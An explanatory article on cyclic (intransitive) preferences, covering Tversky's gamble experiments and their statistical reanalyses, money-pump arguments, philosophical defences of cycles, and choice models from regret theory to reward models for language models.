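Participant 1 in Tversky's experiment exceeded six of the limits, but only slightly, with sums no higher than 2.15 (for gambles a, c and e, for example). With only 20 choices per pair, a misfit at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time, according to Regenwetter and colleagues. Six of the eight participants exceeded at least one limit. Only participant 3, whose highest sum was 2.35, did so by a statistically significant amount, though participant 6 was borderline.

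Iverson and Falmagne had pointed out in 1985 that Tversky's own test was also flawed. He compared his results with a standard statistical table that is not valid when the best-fitting probabilities lie on the edge of what the hypothesis allows, such as at exactly one half. With the correct calculation, only one of his violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted over 600 citations of Tversky's paper in 20 years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's correction.

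They then ran their own experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without screening them. One set of gambles was Tversky's, with the prizes converted to 2007 dollars. In a second set, all five gambles had the same average payout of $8.80, and in a third the prizes were gift certificates, such as one for about 40 film rentals. Each student made 20 choices for every pair in every set. Two of the 54 sets of answers significantly violated the triangle condition, which is about what chance would produce at the 5 percent level. But both came from the same student, which is some reason to take that student's cycles seriously.

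A test that rarely finds violations might just be weak. To check, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with probabilities drawn at random from outside the limits, and the test detected 76.6 percent of them. This suggests that the test would usually detect a large violation, but it could miss a mild cycle, because that person's probabilities could lie much closer to the limits than a typical random point.

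### True preferences and errors

A person can also always have cyclic preferences and still satisfy the triangle condition. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives an example with 100 rounds of the same three questions. In 66 rounds, the person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. In the other 34, they choose the reverse cycle. Every round is cyclic, but each of the three probabilities is 0.66, so their sum is 1.98. These totals can be nearly the same as those of Jim's adviser because they don't show which answers a person gave together.

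Birnbaum's remedy is to keep the answers from each round together. In his true-and-error model, a person's true preferences, which may be cyclic, stay fixed during a round but can change between rounds. The person sometimes answers against them by mistake. Each question has its own error rate, below one half, and the errors are independent.

To estimate the error rates, the experimenter asks each question twice in a round. If the error rate is e, the person gives two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e), since exactly one of the answers must be a mistake. Someone who gives different answers 18 percent of the time therefore has an error rate of 10 percent. Three questions have eight possible patterns of answers, and the error rates determine how often each true pattern leads to each recorded one. For example, a person who truly ranks A, B, C appears cyclic when they answer A against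 B and B against C correctly but make a mistake on A against C. The analyst then looks for the mixture of true patterns that best explains the recorded ones.

Birnbaum illustrates the method with invented data from 200 rounds. The three probabilities add up to 1.99, so the triangle condition holds. But one cyclic pattern appears in 71 rounds, far more often than errors can explain if the true preferences are always transitive. Chi-square, which measures misfit, is about 33 for the best-fitting transitive version of the model. It is only 0.10 for a version in which the person's true preferences are cyclic in 66 percent of the rounds and transitive in the rest.

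Researchers who applied this method to real choices found few cycles. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) used modified versions of Tversky's gambles. In one condition, 327 people chose between gambles with prizes about 100 times larger than Tversky's. Birnbaum reports an estimate that only about 1 percent were truly intransitive. Of the 183 people who answered most consistently, 141 had the same transitive pattern and 17 had its exact reverse.

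Birnbaum also questioned whether the 20 answers to each question in the Illinois experiment were independent, as the test of the triangle condition assumes. For 15 of the 18 students, two rounds tended to agree less the further apart they were, which suggests that preferences drifted during the experiment. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) objected that Birnbaum's later tests of independence had unknown false-alarm rates, and found that the data passed an established test. The dispute affects how far to trust the reported significance levels. Drift isn't evidence of cycles, because a student can change from one transitive ranking to another.

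The most suggestive case in the Illinois data is participant 4, who faced Tversky's gambles in 2007 dollars. This student chose the $25.20 prize over the $23.80 prize 80 percent of the time, $26.60 over $25.20 85 percent of the time, and $28.00 over $26.60 90 percent of the time. But 80 percent of the time, the student also chose $23.80 over $28.00. A ranking can agree with at most three of these four choices, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 3, but they add up to 3.35. The student also made all four cyclic choices in 12 of the 20 rounds. Birnbaum calculates that if the choices were independent and came from transitive rankings, the probability of this would be at most 0.008. He adds that there are five ways to pick four of the five gambles, so the result may still be a coincidence.

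### Newer evidence

Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) argued in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways* that studies disagree because they model the variability of choices differently. They asked whether and how each person's choices satisfy transitivity, and concluded that people's preferences are transitive, but in different ways.

Reports on replications of Tversky's experiment seem to contradict one another. According to *Risky decision making*, recent attempts did not reproduce his pattern. But Ranyard, Montgomery and Konstantinidis, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, reviewed six replications and found that many individuals predictably violated weak stochastic transitivity. The difference may be partly due to the choice of participants, since some of the older studies screened theirs, as Tversky did. Violations of weak stochastic transitivity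 are also weaker evidence of intransitive preferences than they seem, because someone whose preferences are transitive at every moment can produce them if their ranking changes between choices.

Response times may help here, because people usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. Suppose that each day Jim's adviser has one meeting place next door, one 100 metres away and one 200 metres away. On two days A is 100 metres nearer than B, and on the third B is 200 metres nearer than A. She chooses A more often, but should be quicker on the days when she chooses B, because the difference in distance is larger. If someone chooses A over B both more often and more quickly, and the same is true of every pair in the cycle, a changing ranking is a less likely explanation.

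*Identifying non transitive preferences* uses response times to reanalyze two older experiments, and in both it finds some cyclic patterns that no model with transitive preferences and noisy choices can explain. In one of these experiments, Kalenscher and colleagues had classified 18 of their 30 participants as intransitive. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) had already objected, in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, that the index used to classify them was not based on any model of choice. The response-time result doesn't depend on that index, but it assumes a link between response speed and strength of preference.

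Other researchers have looked for cycles using options that have a natural cycle built in, and dice are the simplest example. Die A has the faces 2, 2, 4, 4, 9, 9, die B has 1, 1, 6, 6, 8, 8, and die C has 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7. A rolls higher than B, B rolls higher than C, and C rolls higher than A, each with probability 5/9. Someone who always takes the die more likely to roll higher from each pair will therefore choose in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, studied choices among lotteries based on this cycle and reported cyclic choices. Birnbaum reanalysed their data in 2020 with the true-and-error model, and Butler and Pogrebna wrote that his results generally supported theirs.

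The evidence that some people have stable cyclic preferences is suggestive but not strong. Cycles in a person's choice frequencies are easier to find than cycles in their preferences at one moment, and most people who face Tversky's gambles appear to have transitive preferences. The better evidence for cycles comes from a minority of participants in experiments whose designers chose the options to provoke them, so we can infer little from it about how often cycles occur among other options.

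### The money pump

The standard argument that intransitive preferences are irrational is that a trader could exploit someone who has them. Suppose a collector prefers painting A to painting B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $10 to swap any painting for one she likes better. She starts with A and $100.

1. A dealer offers her C in exchange for A and $10. She accepts, and has C and $90.
2. He offers her B in exchange for C and $10. She accepts, and has B and $80.
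3. He offers her A in exchange for B and $10. She accepts, and has A and $70.

She has paid $30 to get back the painting she started with, and after seven more swaps she will have no money left. Tversky repeats this argument and calls transitivity one of the most compelling principles of rational behaviour, although he doubts that his own participants were irrational.

The argument assumes that the collector's preferences are strong enough to pay for and stay the same as she gets poorer. It also assumes that she considers each offer as if no other would follow. This last assumption is the easiest to reject.

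Suppose she knows that the dealer will make exactly these three offers and will leave as soon as she refuses one. She can work backwards from the third offer, which she would accept, ending up with A and $70. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between keeping C with $90 and ending up with A and $70. She prefers C to A, so she will refuse. At the first offer, she is choosing between A with $100 and C with $90, and she accepts. She makes only one swap, paying $10 for a painting she likes better.

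But looking ahead does not protect her from every scheme, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz showed in 2020. In a version of their scheme with paintings, the collector starts with none and can take only one. On Monday she can buy A for $10. If she waits, she can have B for free on Tuesday. If she waits again, she can have either A or C for free on Wednesday. She knows that on Wednesday she would take C. Since she prefers B to C, she would take B on Tuesday. So on Monday she is choosing between A for $10 and B for free, and if she prefers A by enough, she pays $10 for a painting she could have had for free on Wednesday.

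She could avoid this by deciding on Monday to wait for the free A, and sticking to that plan on Wednesday even though C is on offer. She could also treat the whole week as one choice from a menu of three. Her preference for C over A applies when she can have only those two paintings, and may not settle her choice when B is also available. If she chooses A from the full menu and refuses to swap it later, nobody can pump money out of her. A critic can reply that her pairwise preferences then hardly guide her choices at all, because other options are nearly always available.

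Paying repeatedly for swaps doesn't show that a person has cyclic preferences either. Jim's adviser might pay a dollar on Wednesday to move a meeting from A to B, another on Friday to move the next one from B to C, and a third on Monday to move the one after that from C back to A. She has spent three dollars and is back at A, but each payment bought her a shorter walk.

Another objection to cycles does not depend on trading. Suppose someone prefers job applicant A to B, B to C, and C to A, and chooses by comparing two applicants and then comparing the winner with the third. If they compare A with B first, A wins and then loses to C. If they compare B with C first, B wins and then loses to A. Whoever sets the order can decide who gets the job, which Tversky considered an undesirable property of any decision rule. Refusing to trade does not prevent this, but considering all the applicants together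 can.

### Can a cycle be reasonable?

The economist Peter Fishburn defended intransitive preferences in a 1991 paper, *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory*. His case is strongest for options with several attributes that have no common unit, such as flats that differ in rent, size and distance to work. Suppose that, from best to worst, three flats rank A-B-C by rent, B-C-A by size and C-A-B by distance. Then A beats B on two of the three attributes, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Someone who can't say how many square metres make up for ten minutes on the bus may sensibly choose whichever flat is better on more attributes, and her preferences will then form a cycle.

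Fishburn didn't think someone with intransitive preferences would fall for a money pump, since a sensible person would notice the scheme and stop trading. He compared insisting on transitivity to insisting on Euclidean geometry in physics, which is simpler and more familiar but not the only consistent option. He also developed a utility theory without transitivity in which a best choice still exists if the chooser can use a lottery. In an evenly balanced cycle of three options, a lottery that gives each a one-in-three chance is at least as good as any alternative.

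Paul Anand argued in *The Philosophy of Intransitive Preference* (1993) that we can't use the transitivity axiom alone to tell which behaviour is irrational. Suppose a player is offered two of three nontransitive dice, A, B and C. She picks one, her rival gets the other, and the higher roll wins. She should pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, because each of these choices wins with probability 5/9. If she followed any fixed ranking of the dice, she would pick the worse die for at least one pair.

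A defender of transitivity can reply that the player's preferences aren't cyclic. She always prefers a 5/9 chance of winning to a 4/9 chance, and holding A against B is a different option from holding A against C. Anand answers that any cycle can be redescribed this way. If defenders may always redescribe the options, the axiom rules out no behaviour, but if they may never do so, a player who follows the axiom will lose more often. They therefore need a rule for which differences make two options distinct, and the axiom doesn't contain one. The philosopher John Broome proposed that a difference counts if it makes a preference between the two options reasonable. Whether a person is irrational then depends on a judgment about what is reasonable as well as on transitivity.

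The dice defence works because the rejected option affects what the player gets. This is not true of Tversky's gambles, since gamble a pays the same whether the alternative was b or e. Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie argued in 2015 that the alternative can still provide information. Someone unsure what counts as a good value on an unfamiliar scale can learn from the other option, and so may reasonably judge the same option differently in different pairs.

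*Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) makes a broader case, based on the idea that the importance of a difference need not grow in proportion to its size. Several differences that are each too small to matter may then add up to one that matters a great deal. Tversky gives the example of a car buyer. The basic model costs $2,089. The buyer adds power steering, a radio and other extras, each of which seems worth its price, until the car costs $2,593. He then finds he would rather have the basic car than spend the additional $504. One objection is that the $78 for power steering is the same $78 whether he pays it alone or as part of a larger sum, so if he ignores each small amount, he has just failed to keep track of the total.

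Tversky argued that people can reasonably use a shortcut that sometimes produces cycles, even if some of the choices in a cycle are wrong. Comparing options one attribute at a time and ignoring small differences takes less effort than a full calculation and usually leads to nearly the same choice. In his experiment, choosing the bigger prize from a neighbouring pair of gambles lowered the average payout by only 6 to 12 cents.

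It is easier to check whether a person is irrational by their own standards. Most of Tversky's participants said that people's preferences should be transitive, and he cites a 1965 study by MacCrimmon in which people who saw their own intransitive choices tended to change them. For these people, the cycle was a mistake they wanted to correct, whereas the dice player would have no reason to change anything.

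Transitive choices can also be worse than cyclic ones. Someone who always took the bigger prize in Tversky's experiment would be transitive, but would choose a over e, which lowers their average payout by 37 cents. The participants who chose in a cycle usually chose e over a, so if they matched the transitive chooser on the other pairs, they could expect to win more money.

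## Which models can represent cyclic preferences?

There is little evidence that individuals have stable cyclic preferences, but researchers can't look for cycles with a model that rules them out, as BTL does. Psychologists and economists have described ways of choosing that can produce cycles. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have mostly developed formulas that fit cycles without explaining why they occur.

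### Small differences that add up

The simplest explanation of cyclic preferences is a rule with a threshold, which Tversky called a lexicographic semiorder. The chooser first compares two options on the most important attribute. If the difference is large enough, the chooser picks the option that is better on that attribute. Otherwise the chooser ignores the difference and moves on to the next attribute.

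Suppose a shopper cares most about a phone's battery life but ignores differences of less than two hours. When two phones are that close, she buys the cheaper one.

| Phone | Battery life | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 hours | $300 |
| B | 11.5 hours | $350 |
| C | 13 hours | $400 |

A and B differ by only 1.5 hours, so she takes A, which is cheaper. She takes B over C for the same reason. But A and C differ by three hours, so she takes C over A. The car buyer who chooses by fuel use when the difference is large, and by comfort otherwise, follows a similar rule. That rule produces no cycle because the cars rank in the same order on both attributes.

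Tversky's additive-difference model replaces the threshold with a gradual function. The chooser takes the difference between two options on each attribute, converts it to points using that attribute's own function, and adds up the points. Swapping the two options reverses the sign of the points.

Suppose the shopper gives a phone one point for every $50 it saves, and d²/3 points for d extra hours of battery life. Comparing A with B, she gives A 1 point for price and B 0.75 points for battery life, so A wins by 0.25. B beats C by the same margin. Comparing A with C, she gives A 2 points for price and C 3 points for battery life, so C wins by 1.

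The cycle occurs because the battery function is curved. Two gaps of 1.5 hours get 1.5 points in total, but one gap of three hours gets 3. If the functions were straight lines, the points for the two small gaps would always add up to the points for the large one. The shopper could then give each phone a single score and compare the scores. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, only straight lines guarantee transitivity. With two attributes, the functions can curve as long as one is a rescaled copy of the other.

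A lexicographic semiorder is an extreme case, in which the function for the main attribute stays at zero up to the threshold and then jumps so high that no other attribute can outweigh it.

### Value that belongs to a pair

In 1982, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately David Bell, proposed regret theory, which applies a similar idea to gambles. They assumed that people care both about what they get and about what they would have got from the option they rejected.

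Take three gambles on the colour of a ball, where each colour is equally likely.

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| B | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| C | $30 | $10 | $20 |

Each gamble pays $10, $20 or $30 with equal chances, so someone who looks at each gamble separately has no reason to prefer one to another. But a person who takes A instead of B gets $10 less if the ball is red or white, and $20 more if it is blue. If missing out on $20 feels more than twice as bad as missing out on $10, she will prefer A to B. By the same reasoning, she will prefer B to C, and C to A.

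Let ψ(x, y) be the advantage of getting x when the rejected gamble would have paid y, with ψ(y, x) = −ψ(x, y). The person prefers A to B if the average of ψ over the colours is positive. If ψ is the square of the difference in dollars, with a minus sign for a loss, then A's average advantage over B is (400 − 100 − 100)/3, or about 67.

The direction of the cycle depends on ψ. Someone who prefers the gamble that pays more on most colours has the reverse cycle, since B pays more than A on two of the three colours.

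Peter Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear utility, also from 1982, assigns a number φ(x, y) to each pair of prizes. To compare two lotteries, the chooser averages φ over every combination of a prize from one and a prize from the other, weighted by their probabilities. Unlike regret theory, this doesn't match prizes by colour, so the chooser is indifferent between the gambles A, B and C. It can still produce cycles among lotteries with different prizes. If φ is 1 when the first prize is higher and −1 when it is lower, the nontransitive dice form a cycle in which each die has an advantage of 5/9 − 4/9, or 1/9, over the next.

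Both theories reduce to ordinary expected utility when the advantage of x over y is u(x) − u(y), the difference between two separate values. Otherwise, they assign numbers only to pairs of options, not to individual options.

### A vote among attributes

Fishburn's defence of cycles included someone who takes whichever flat is better on more attributes. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, turned this rule into a statistical model. Each option has a score on each of an odd number of attributes. Two options have a separate noisy contest on every attribute, and the chooser takes the option that wins most of the contests. If A wins the three contests with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

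P(A over B) = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

The first three terms each include the case where A wins everything, so the last term removes the two extra counts.

Suppose the flats rank A-B-C by rent, B-C-A by size and C-A-B by distance to work, and score 2, 1 and 0 in that order on each attribute. A is then one point ahead of B on rent, two points behind on size and one point ahead on distance. With logistic noise, A wins these contests with probabilities 0.73, 0.12 and 0.73, so it wins at least two of the three, and is chosen over B, 58 percent of the time. B is chosen over C and C over A equally often, which gives a mild cycle. If the gaps were four times as large, each of these choices would be made 96 percent of the time.

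Random utility models with independent noise can't produce cycles this strong. They can produce weaker ones if the noise differs between options, as it does with the dice. In a cycle of three options, at least one of the three choice probabilities must be 0.618 or lower. This limit rises with the length of the cycle, but never above 0.75.

Three attributes are enough to match any probabilities among three options as closely as one likes, but not every pattern among five or more.

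Makhijani and Ugander also counted cycles in real data and found few in most datasets. In ratings of 100 jokes, 90 of the 161,700 possible triples were cyclic. In matches between the 35 characters of a fighting game, 476 of the 6,545 possible triples (about 7 percent) were cyclic. The joke data pool many people's rankings, so the 90 cycles do not show that any individual had cyclic preferences.

### Splitting the log odds into scores and cycles

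Regret theory and Fishburn's theory predict which option a person prefers, but not how often she chooses it. A simple way to get probabilities is to treat the advantage of A over B as the log odds:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−s(A,B)), where s(A,B) = −s(B,A).

If the phone shopper's points are log odds, she chooses A over B 56 percent of the time, B over C 56 percent of the time, and C over A 73 percent of the time. BTL is the special case in which s(A,B) is the difference between a score for A and a score for B.

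The general form fits any set of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so on its own it predicts nothing about pairs that nobody has compared. It is useful because it separates what scores can explain from what they can't. Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye showed how to do this in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2011), using a result from geometry called the Hodge decomposition.

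If the log odds are available for every pair, an option's score is the sum of its log odds against all the others, divided by the number of options. For each pair, the difference between the two scores is the score part of the log odds, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

For example, if the log odds are 1.2 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and −0.6 for C over A, then A's score is (1.2 + 0.6)/3 = 0.6. B's score is (−1.2 + 0.9)/3 = −0.1, and C's is (−0.9 − 0.6)/3 = −0.5.

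| Pair | Log odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C over A | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0.5 |
| Sum around the loop | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The score part adds up to zero around a loop, so the cyclic part accounts for the entire cycle sum. With three options, the cyclic part divides that sum equally among the three pairs. The scores minimize the sum of squared errors from the log odds. The squared log odds add up to 2.61, of which the score part contributes 1.86 and the cyclic part 0.75, so the cyclic part makes up 29 percent of the total sum of squares.

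Fitting BTL to many choices with these probabilities, spread equally over the three pairs, would give gaps of 0.68 and 0.43 instead of 0.7 and 0.4, because the fit matches the number of wins rather than the log odds.

A nonzero cycle sum doesn't imply a preference cycle. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, give exact conditions for violating each form of stochastic transitivity when A beats B and B beats C. Choices violate strong stochastic transitivity if the cycle sum exceeds the smaller of those two log odds, and moderate stochastic transitivity if it exceeds the larger. They violate weak stochastic transitivity, and so form a cycle, only if it exceeds the sum of the two log odds. In the example, the cycle sum of 1.5 exceeds both log odds, 0.9 and 1.2, but not their sum of 2.1, so only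 weak stochastic transitivity holds, and the ranking is A, B, C.

When there is a real cycle, the score part can be misleading. The phone shopper's log odds of 0.25, 0.25 and 1 give scores of −0.25 for A, 0 for B and 0.25 for C. These scores rank the phones C, B, A, although she usually takes B over C and A over B. C comes first because its one win, over A, is by a large margin.

Missing comparisons can add a third part to the decomposition, called the harmonic part, which represents inconsistency around loops that can't be divided into triangles of compared options. For example, if people compare A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but never A with C or B with D, the loop contains no such triangle.

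### From game players to AI outputs

When there are many options, most pairs are never compared, and a model with a separate parameter for each pair can't predict preferences for those pairs. Researchers therefore give each option a short list of numbers and calculate s(A,B) from the lists for A and B.

Chen and Joachims proposed the blade-chest model in 2016 for games and other contests. Each player has a blade vector for attack, a chest vector for defence and an ordinary score. In one version,

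s(A,B) = blade_A · chest_B − blade_B · chest_A + score_A − score_B,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A player can therefore be strong against one opponent's defence and weak against another's. According to Makhijani and Ugander, the model works well when the vectors have about as many entries as there are players, but short vectors improve only modestly on BTL. They compared it with their majority-vote model on nine datasets, allowing both about three numbers per option. The two predicted elections and fighting-game matches about equally well. On the jokes, the typical error in a predicted probability was 0.021 for the majority vote and 0.031 for blade-chest.

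Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018 for rating game-playing AI agents, also adds a cyclic term to a difference in ratings. In the simplest version, each agent has a rating and a point (x, y) on a plane, and the cyclic term is

x_A y_B − y_A x_B.

Swapping A and B reverses its sign. It is also the blade-chest term for vectors with a single entry, where x is the blade and y is the chest.

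Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, applied this formula to reward models and called the result the General Preference Model. A network takes a prompt and an output and returns a vector with an even number of entries. Each pair of entries is a point (x, y) on a plane, and s(A,B) is a weighted sum of the terms x_A y_B − y_A x_B, with prompt-dependent weights and no separate score.

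For two points at distance 1 from the centre, the term equals the sine of the angle from A to B. Put rock at 0 degrees, scissors at 120 and paper at 240, and let the weight be 1. The coordinates are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). For rock against scissors,

s = 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866 = sin 120°,

so rock wins with probability 0.70. The angle from scissors to paper is also 120 degrees, and so is the angle from paper round to rock. Each option beats the next with probability 0.70, and all three scores in the Hodge decomposition are zero.

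BTL would fit almost perfectly if the points lay close together on the circle. At 0, 20 and 40 degrees, the first option beats the second and the second beats the third with log odds of 0.34, and the first beats the third with log odds of 0.64, so the cycle sum is only 0.04. The formula gives BTL exactly if every y is 1, since the term is then x_A − x_B. Zhang and colleagues fix the length of the vectors at 1, so with two entries their model can only approximate BTL. A fixed length would also limit the log odds to the sine's maximum of 1, which is a probability of 0.73. They avoid this limit through the weights and by dividing s by 0.1 during training.

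A network that reads two outputs together and predicts which one people will choose can also represent cycles. But comparing every pair among ten outputs takes 45 readings, instead of the ten needed to read each output separately, and its prediction can depend on which output comes first.

### How well does the General Preference Model work?

Zhang and colleagues trained BTL reward models and General Preference Models on the same set of about 80,000 comparisons, starting from two small language models. They tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model identifies the better of two outputs. With the 2-billion-parameter language model, accuracy was 74.85 percent for BTL and 82.29 percent for the General Preference Model. With the 8-billion-parameter one, it was 90.56 percent and 91.90 percent. The General Preference Model results are the best from four vector lengths,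 which slightly overstates its advantage.

Cycles in the test data can't explain the improvement. Each RewardBench prompt has one better output and one worse one, so the data contains no cycles, and a model that gives each output a single score could rank every pair correctly. The improvement must come from something else, such as easier training or a more flexible final layer.

Zhang and colleagues also built a test that contains cycles. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model had rated outputs for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, and looked for outputs that form a cycle when the criterion changes from pair to pair. For example, they might prefer A to B because A is more honest, B to C because B is more helpful, and C to A because C is more truthful. This gave four datasets of 216 to 363 examples each.

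Zhang and colleagues tested both models on the four training datasets, but with different comparison pairs. The General Preference Model reached 100 percent accuracy on all four, while BTL reached 62.4, 61.6, 50.0 and 62.9 percent. A model that gives each item a single score can get at most two of the three pairs in a three-way cycle right. Three of BTL's four results are therefore close to the best it could do, although Zhang and colleagues describe its performance as like random guessing.

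The test shows that the model can represent cyclic preferences. It isn't evidence that people have them, because the researchers created the cycles by changing the criterion from pair to pair. If the model were given the criterion for each pair as input, four ordinary scores per output would fit the same data without any cycle.

### Putting the score back

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found that the General Preference Model with two entries per vector can't represent three outputs that form a cycle and a fourth that beats them all. In this model, an output beats only those in the half circle ahead of it, so the three outputs would all have to lie in the half circle ahead of the fourth. But points within a half circle always form a ranking, so those three could not form a cycle.

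Longer vectors help, but Huang and colleagues proved that at any fixed length, the model can't represent some cycles together with an output that beats every member. Zhang and colleagues had earlier proved that the model can represent any pattern of preferences, but only if the vectors get longer as the number of outputs grows.

Huang and colleagues add a score to the cyclic term, so that a good enough output can beat everything in a cycle. This hybrid has the same formula as multidimensional Elo, apart from the network and the prompt. They tested it on artificial data with three outputs in a cycle and a fourth that beats them all. Accuracy first rose from about 50 to 75 percent, the level for a model that ranks the best output first but is at chance within the cycle. It then rose towards 100 percent as the models learned the cycle. The hybrid reached 75 percent faster than a General Preference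 Model with four entries and ended with higher accuracy. With two entries, the General Preference Model failed to capture the cycle.

The advantage was much smaller on RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark in which the reward model usually has to pick the best of four outputs. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Reward model | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BTL | 55.93 | 70.10 |
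| General Preference Model, 2 entries | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| General Preference Model, 4 entries | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| Hybrid, score and 2 entries | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| Hybrid, score and 4 entries | 57.12 | 70.67 |

The General Preference Model no longer has a clear lead over BTL, and the hybrid is ahead by about one point. It is hard to tell whether a gap this small is real. When Huang and colleagues removed the fixed vector length from the larger hybrid with four entries, which should have made it worse, its average rose from 70.67 to 71.25. They also stress the hybrid's lead on questions with several equally good answers, but for the larger model that lead is 74.51 to 73.53 percent, a difference of one question in about a hundred.

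The hybrid also doesn't fully separate scores from cycles. Its vector part is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero, and in one trained model the average was about (0.13, −0.51). The vectors therefore contained some of the ranking, so the model's score is not the same as the score part of the Hodge decomposition.

Okahara and colleagues separate the two parts by building the decomposition into a Bayesian model. Each pair's log odds are a score difference plus a cyclic term, and the prior pulls the cyclic terms towards zero unless the data strongly support them. The model can also include known facts about a pair. It gives a probability that the choices satisfy each form of stochastic transitivity, rather than a yes-or-no test result.

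In simulations by Okahara and colleagues with ten options and 20 comparisons per pair, their model's 95 percent intervals contained the true log odds about 93 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for BTL's. But they generated the data from their own model and made the cyclic part large, so BTL was bound to do badly.

They then applied it to animals. In a 1936–1937 record of 10,693 fights among ten canaries, the cyclic part made up 43 percent of the total, and the estimated probability of a real cycle was practically 1. For nine guanacos, with 503 recorded conflicts, the estimated probability that the animals could be ranked was 0.63, which is inconclusive.

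### Many parameters, hard fitting and no ranking

A model that allows every possible cycle needs many more parameters than one that uses only scores. With 100 options, there are 99 independent score differences, and the cyclic part adds 4,851 parameters. A prior can constrain these parameters, but if two options are never compared, the cyclic term for that pair is still a guess based on the model's assumptions.

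Models that give each option a short list of numbers avoid this growth but are harder to fit. The log-likelihood of BTL is concave, so it has no false peaks, and a method that keeps improving the fit will reach the best one. Makhijani and Ugander proved that a model whose parameters all belong to individual options can't both have a concave log-likelihood and allow cycles.

A model cannot represent cyclic preferences if the logarithm of its win probability is a concave function of the two players' parameters. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability above one half. By concavity, averaging the parameters of the three matches gives a match that the first player also wins with a probability above one half. But A, B and C each appear once as the first player and once as the second, so the two players in the average match have identical parameters. Each must then win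 half the time, which is a contradiction.

Makhijani and Ugander state their result for every parametric model, which is too broad, because a model with a separate parameter for each pair is an ordinary logistic regression, which has a concave log-likelihood and can fit cycles. In practice, local maxima may not matter much, since they fitted each of their models from several starting points and got almost equally good results.

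A model with cycles may also give no ranking. Okahara and colleagues suggest sorting the options into groups, so that every option in a higher group very probably beats every option in a lower one. Under a strict standard of proof, the ten canaries all fell into the same group. The model could still show which birds usually beat which others, but picking a winner, or training an AI model towards the best output, requires a further rule.

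Even a perfect fit doesn't explain why a cycle exists. In one of the canary cycles, a female usually beat her mate, he usually beat another male, and that male usually beat her. This makes sense because the observer had recorded in the 1930s that males generally dominated females, but that females tended to dominate their own mates in the breeding season. Okahara and colleagues included sex and mating in their model, and these explained 82 percent of the score part but only 34 percent of the cyclic part. They could not include the season, so some of the remaining cycles may come from combining fights from different months.

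The same problem arises with people. If the three vectors at 120 degrees have a weight of 0.8, the log odds are 0.693 and each option beats the next with probability 2/3. The diner with three moods, who never has a cyclic preference, produces the same probabilities. The majority-vote model can also match them, as can an additive-difference rule with suitable curves.

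## Which models represent biased or context-dependent judgment?

A person's choices can be transitive and still be wrong in a predictable direction. Suppose annotators compare three answers to a question. A is short and worth 1, B is long and worth 0.5, and C is short and worth 0. The annotators like length, which adds 1 to B's appeal. They choose B over A 62 percent of the time, B over C 82 percent and A over C 73 percent. The log odds add up to zero around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, so BTL fits these choices exactly, with scores of 1 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C.

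*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that if each option's appeal is its worth plus any fixed bonus, such as one for looking familiar, the BTL scores include the bonus and nothing in the choices looks inconsistent. A developer can add a term for length to the model, but can't tell from the data how much of that term is bias, since some long answers are better because they say more.

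Other biases change from one pair to the next, or depend on which other options are available. BTL can't represent these, but researchers have built several kinds of models that can.

### Noisy choosers and biased labels

AI researchers often describe imperfect choosers as Boltzmann-rational, after a formula from physics. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how reliably the chooser picks the better option. For two options,

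P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(value of A − value of B)).

If A is worth 1 more than B, the chooser takes A half the time when β is 0, 73 percent of the time when β is 1, and 99 percent when β is 5. (This β is not the penalty weight in direct preference optimisation.) When β is the same for every choice, the model is BTL with scores equal to β times the values, so β adds something to BTL only if it varies between choices.

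*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) proposed lowering β for labels that probably reflect a cognitive bias. In a famous example of such a bias, most people who read that Linda is outspoken and cares about discrimination think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

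In their method, an AI judge reads the question, the two answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice shows a bias. The label then gets

β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D)),

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a D of 0.2 gives a β of 0.95 and a D of 0.8 gives 0.05. Because D depends on the answer chosen, an annotator who avoids the trap keeps a high β.

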